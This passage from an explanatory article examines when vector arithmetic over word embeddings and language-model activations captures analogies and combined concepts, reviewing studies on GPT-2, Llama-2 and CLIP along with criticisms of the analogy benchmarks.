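| Opposites | possibly, impossibly | 49 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | Angola, kwanza | 19 | 9.2% |

The theory assumes that skip-gram fits the text perfectly, but skip-gram fits rare word pairs less well, which may be why currency analogies do so badly. Words with several meanings also cause problems, because each word has only one vector. The analogy "open" is to "closed" as "high" is to "low" makes sense to people, but all four words have other uses that affect their vectors.

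Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason why the ratios might match in the first place. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute multiplies the probability of a context word by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. Taking logs turns the multiplication into addition, so each attribute contributes its own vector. If we write 1 for yes and −1 for no, with "royal" first and "female" second, then

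(1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

which is king − man + woman = queen. The analogy doesn't depend on any particular pair of words. It survives in the theory even if we delete every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", because the rest of the vocabulary still reflects the same attributes. Earlier experiments had found this in real text too.

Some words don't combine so independently. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) derives the error that results from treating the contexts of two words together as the sum of their separate contexts. For a context word c, the error is zero if the two words are as strongly linked near c as they are in general. "Hot" and "dog" probably don't meet this condition near "mustard", where they are likely to be more strongly linked than usual.

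Attributes that vary continuously or in a cycle don't produce parallelograms. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026), how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, which makes the vectors for the months form a loop in both word embeddings and language models. On a perfect circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so February − January + July lands closest to June instead of August. A model can still move from one month to the next by rotating the vector instead of adding a fixed one.

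### What happens when the inputs can be answers

When Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues looked for the word nearest to the result, they discarded the three input words. This matters because, for vectors of length 1, a candidate x is ranked by

x · king − x · man + x · woman

and can score well just by being close to "king". Suppose the cosines between the four words are as follows.

| Candidate | With "king" | With "man" | With "woman" | Score |
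|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| queen | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| woman | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The closest word to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "king" itself, so the arithmetic hasn't moved the vector far enough from its starting point. The test counts "queen" as the answer only because it excludes the input words. "Queen" is also the closest other word to "king", so we would have found it without using "man" or "woman". Many grammar questions probably have the same weakness, since "cars" is likely to be one of the nearest words to "car".

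*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) argued that because the method for solving analogies has rules like this built in, its success is doubtful evidence about the geometry of the space. *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) showed that the method depends on how similar the words' vectors already are, and argued against using it as a benchmark.

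These criticisms undermine the claim that word vectors form near-perfect parallelograms, but the differences between vectors may still carry information about relations. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared parallelograms with people's judgements of how similar two relations are and found a better match for some relations than for others.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, separated the effect of parallelograms from that of nearness. They took people's answers to 846 analogy problems from an earlier study and had six language models answer the same problems. Then they asked 390 people to rate 4,048 of the completed analogies. On average, five of the six models got slightly higher ratings than people did, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.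 The models' answers fitted parallelograms better and used rarer words. These two differences explained the higher ratings, but nearness didn't. For example, raters preferred "monarch" to "king" as the answer to "diary is to person as crown is to".

The earlier study found that nearness is a better predictor than parallelograms of the answers people come up with. So the parallelogram seems to be a better description of what makes an analogy good than of how people produce one. Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in GloVe vectors, so their result doesn't show that language models use this arithmetic internally.

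### Grass plus blue minus green

Fong and Vedaldi tried the same arithmetic on the segmentation vectors from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after scaling each to length 1.

| Calculation | Closest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10), greenhouse (0.10), purple (0.09), water (0.09) |
| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21), brown (0.18), sand (0.16), patio (0.15) |
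| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29), brush (0.29), bush (0.28), green (0.25) |
| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10), grass (0.09), mountain pass (0.09), backpack (0.09) |

None of the lists includes an input. Fong and Vedaldi don't mention excluding the inputs, but they almost certainly did. If the scores are cosines, the score of "person" in the last row would be

√((1 − s) / 2)

where s is the cosine between "person" and "torso". To miss the list, "person" would have to score less than about 0.09, which requires s to be above 0.98. The closest pair of segmentation vectors they report, "wheel" and "bicycle", has a cosine of only 0.86. If "person" and "torso" were that close, "person" would score 0.26 and come first.

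The score for "sky", 0.17, is no better than chance. Among 682 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the best match with any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2, and the fifth best about 0.15. A perfect parallelogram would give "sky" a score of 1. Although "sky" is the closest concept to the result, the two are 80 degrees apart. Of the four calculations, only tree − wood has scores clearly above chance.

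The ranking is better evidence than the score. If the ranking were random, "sky" would come first about once in 679 tries. Its lead over the second concept is 0.07, versus about 0.02 for a typical set of random vectors. The concepts closest to grass − green also make sense, since most are kinds of ground that aren't green. The two concepts closest to person − torso are other body parts, but the next are grass and a mountain pass.

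However, nearness could explain these rankings just as it explains many word analogies. The sky is usually blue, so "sky" may be one of the closest concepts to "blue" even without adding "grass" or subtracting "green". Plants and bushes may be the closest concepts to "tree" whether or not we subtract "wood". To rule this out, Fong and Vedaldi would have had to compare each list with the neighbours of the individual inputs. They also show only four calculations and don't explain how they chose them. A convincing test would use a long list of analogies fixed in advance.

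### Relation vectors in language models

A language model might use vector addition to answer a question. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. At each layer, they multiplied the residual stream by the model's output matrix to find the word the model would output if it stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and switched to "Warsaw" in layer 19.

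They traced the switch to the vector that the MLP in that layer adds to the residual stream. This vector plays the part of Warsaw − Poland:

Poland + relation vector ≈ Warsaw

If the vector stands for "capital of" in general, it should also turn "China" into "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues tested this with a repeated string of unrelated words, such as "table mug free China", which gives no hint that the next word should be a capital. They replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with the relation vector. The correct capital became the model's top prediction for 21.3% of countries, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd.

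They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense. The correct answer became the top choice 53.5% of the time for capitalisation but only 7.8% for the past tense. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lowercase.

These percentages are low, but the test is much harder than the one for word vectors. The correct answer had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including the input word, and each relation vector came from a single example. The experiment also changes what the model does, whereas a nearest-neighbour search only describes where its vectors lie. The results are good evidence that GPT-2 Medium sometimes answers by adding a vector that doesn't depend on the question's subject.

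The method often failed, though. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, perhaps because the model hadn't learned their capitals well. The method worked well for capitalisation in GPT-J, a larger model with six billion parameters, but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. Both models are old, and Merullo and colleagues had to choose the layers by hand.

The model also seems to use the mechanism only when it has to recall the answer. When the prompt already contained the capital, "Warsaw" appeared without "Poland" coming first. Merullo and colleagues also compared two versions of a colour task in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. The model had to capitalise a word from the prompt in one version and only copy it in the other. Removing 24 MLPs lowered accuracy by 73% on the capitalising version and by 17% on the copying version.

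They found no sign of the mechanism for relations in which several items share an answer, such as people and their nationalities. GPT-2 Medium still answered 73% of the nationality questions correctly, so it must find those answers in another way. A fixed offset doesn't suit such relations because if adding the same vector to both "Balzac" and "Monet" gave exactly "French", the two names would need identical vectors.

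Two later papers support the general idea. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) gives a theory in which a transformer answers by adding a task vector to the vector for the query word. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) finds that, in six language models, query words and answer words form separate clusters in a small part of the activation space. A single offset from queries to answers would produce such clusters, but the clusters don't show that each answer lies at that offset from its own query.

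### Filtering out irrelevant information

A language model's activations for "Beijing" reflect its spelling as well as its meaning, and the spelling can make vector arithmetic return the wrong word. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a meaning part and a spelling part, which are perpendicular and both have length 1. Suppose also that Athens − Greece + China equals Beijing exactly for the meaning parts. The spelling parts of the four words are unrelated, so they don't cancel. The result is the meaning part of "Beijing" combined with the spelling parts of the other three words, and its cosine with the full "Beijing" vector is only 0.35. If the meaning parts of "China" and "Beijing" have a cosine of 0.5, the result is closer to "China", with a cosine of 0.53, because it includes the spelling part of "China". Without the spelling parts, the cosine would be 1 for "Beijing" and 0.5 for "China".

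Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did this kind of filtering in Llama-2-7B using attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens. Each head's weights determine which part of the residual stream it copies. Feucht and colleagues added up the weight matrices of the 80 heads that copy meanings most strongly, and multiplied each word's activations by the sum before doing the arithmetic. They made a second filter from the 80 heads that copy exact tokens most strongly.

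| Kind of analogy | Accuracy with unfiltered activations | Accuracy with the matching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, such as Athens − Greece + China | 47% | 80% |
| Word forms, such as coding − code + dance | about 30% | about 80% |

For capital cities, the filtered arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after it had seen five examples. The filter for meanings helped little with word forms, and vice versa. The arithmetic worked for plural nouns with either filter, but for plural verbs, such as "searches", it worked only with the filter for tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because a verb's plural form has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning.

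The improvement is more convincing than the original results for word vectors because this test allowed the inputs as answers. Many of the errors for word forms were inputs. But only words from the same task could be answers, so "Beijing" was compared with other capitals and countries rather than the whole vocabulary. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a filter made from all the attention heads did at least as well as the specialised ones.

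Accuracy stayed the same when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 most important of the filters' 4,096 dimensions. So the relations occupy a small part of the activation space, and the other dimensions can obscure them. Because the filters are linear, they leave the addition and subtraction unchanged and affect only which differences count when we look for the nearest word, much as the choice of inner product does.

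Vector arithmetic failed for opposites with every filter, as expected from the geometry. If "opposite of" were a fixed offset, possible − impossible would equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have the same vector.

On their project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that Merullo and colleagues' relation vectors may be the same as differences like Athens − Greece in the filtered space. In that case, the later MLPs would do the arithmetic on information the attention heads had copied. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two kinds of vector in one model.

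### Combining two properties

Addition can also combine two properties, rather than replace one word with another. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis to extract concept vectors from CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs. One vector picked out white birds and another small birds. Their sum should have picked out small white birds, but it didn't.

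They then tested several methods on three datasets with known properties: rendered shapes in different colours, birds, and true or false statements on different topics. For each image or statement, they calculated the cosine with every basic concept vector, such as "red" and "sphere". A linear model used these cosines to detect combinations, such as red spheres. The table gives its mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

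| How they obtained the vectors | Shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Their own method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Vectors from labelled examples did best or tied for best on every dataset, so the embeddings themselves allow concepts to combine. Methods that work without labels produce vectors that combine less well, even when those vectors detect the individual concepts well. Stein and colleagues designed a method to fix this, but it clearly helped only with the simple shapes. On birds and statements it scored slightly below older methods.

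Their method relies on a pattern in the vectors from labelled examples. Colours were roughly perpendicular to shapes, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.19, while any two colours had a cosine of about −0.5. They prove that this pattern is likely under simple assumptions. The −0.5 is partly automatic, because they had subtracted the average embedding. If red, green and blue are equally common, the three colour vectors then add up to zero, and three vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of exactly −0.5. Because the sum is zero, red + green = −blue, so adding red and green gives "not blue" rather than an object that is both red and green.

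In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues built on the causal inner product to describe a related geometry for hierarchies, in which the vector for a narrow concept is the vector for the broader concept plus a perpendicular step. For example, "animal" might be (2, 0), "dog" (2, 1) and "cat" (2, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "dog" leaves (0, 1), which distinguishes dogs from other animals. Adding dog − cat to "cat" changes the kind of animal but leaves the "animal" component unchanged. They found this pattern in the Gemma and Llama 3 models for hundreds of nouns from WordNet, although it depends on their way of measuring angles.

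### When addition works

Addition works exactly if each property shifts the activations by a fixed amount, whatever the other properties are:

activation = base + colour + shape

The base is what all the images have in common. The average over red images and the average over spheres both contain the base, so adding them counts it twice. Stein and colleagues therefore subtracted the overall average first. An analogy such as king − man + woman doesn't need this step, because adding two vectors and subtracting one leaves one copy of the base.

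The vectors also have to be encoding directions, not readout vectors. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, the differences of means for dogs and cats are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their sum, (2, 2), is the change in activations when a photograph contains both animals. The classifiers' vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add to (0, 0), even though each is a perfect detector. Fong and Vedaldi's vectors are also trained detectors, which may be one reason "sky" scored so low.

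Differences of means can be wrong if the examples are unbalanced. When most of the red pictures were also striped, the vectors were (2, 1.2) for red and (1.2, 2) for stripes. Their sum, (3.2, 3.2), has the right direction but is 60% longer than the correct sum, (2, 2). Subtraction works less well, because removing "red" from a red, striped picture leaves (0, 0.8) and so also removes more than half of the stripes.

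A researcher with labels for both color and size can test the main condition, which is that "white" shifts the activations in the same way for small and large birds. The test is to subtract the average activation for other small birds from the average for small white birds, then do the same for large birds. If the two differences have about the same direction and length, the condition holds, and adding the vectors for "white" and "small" should give a vector for small white birds.
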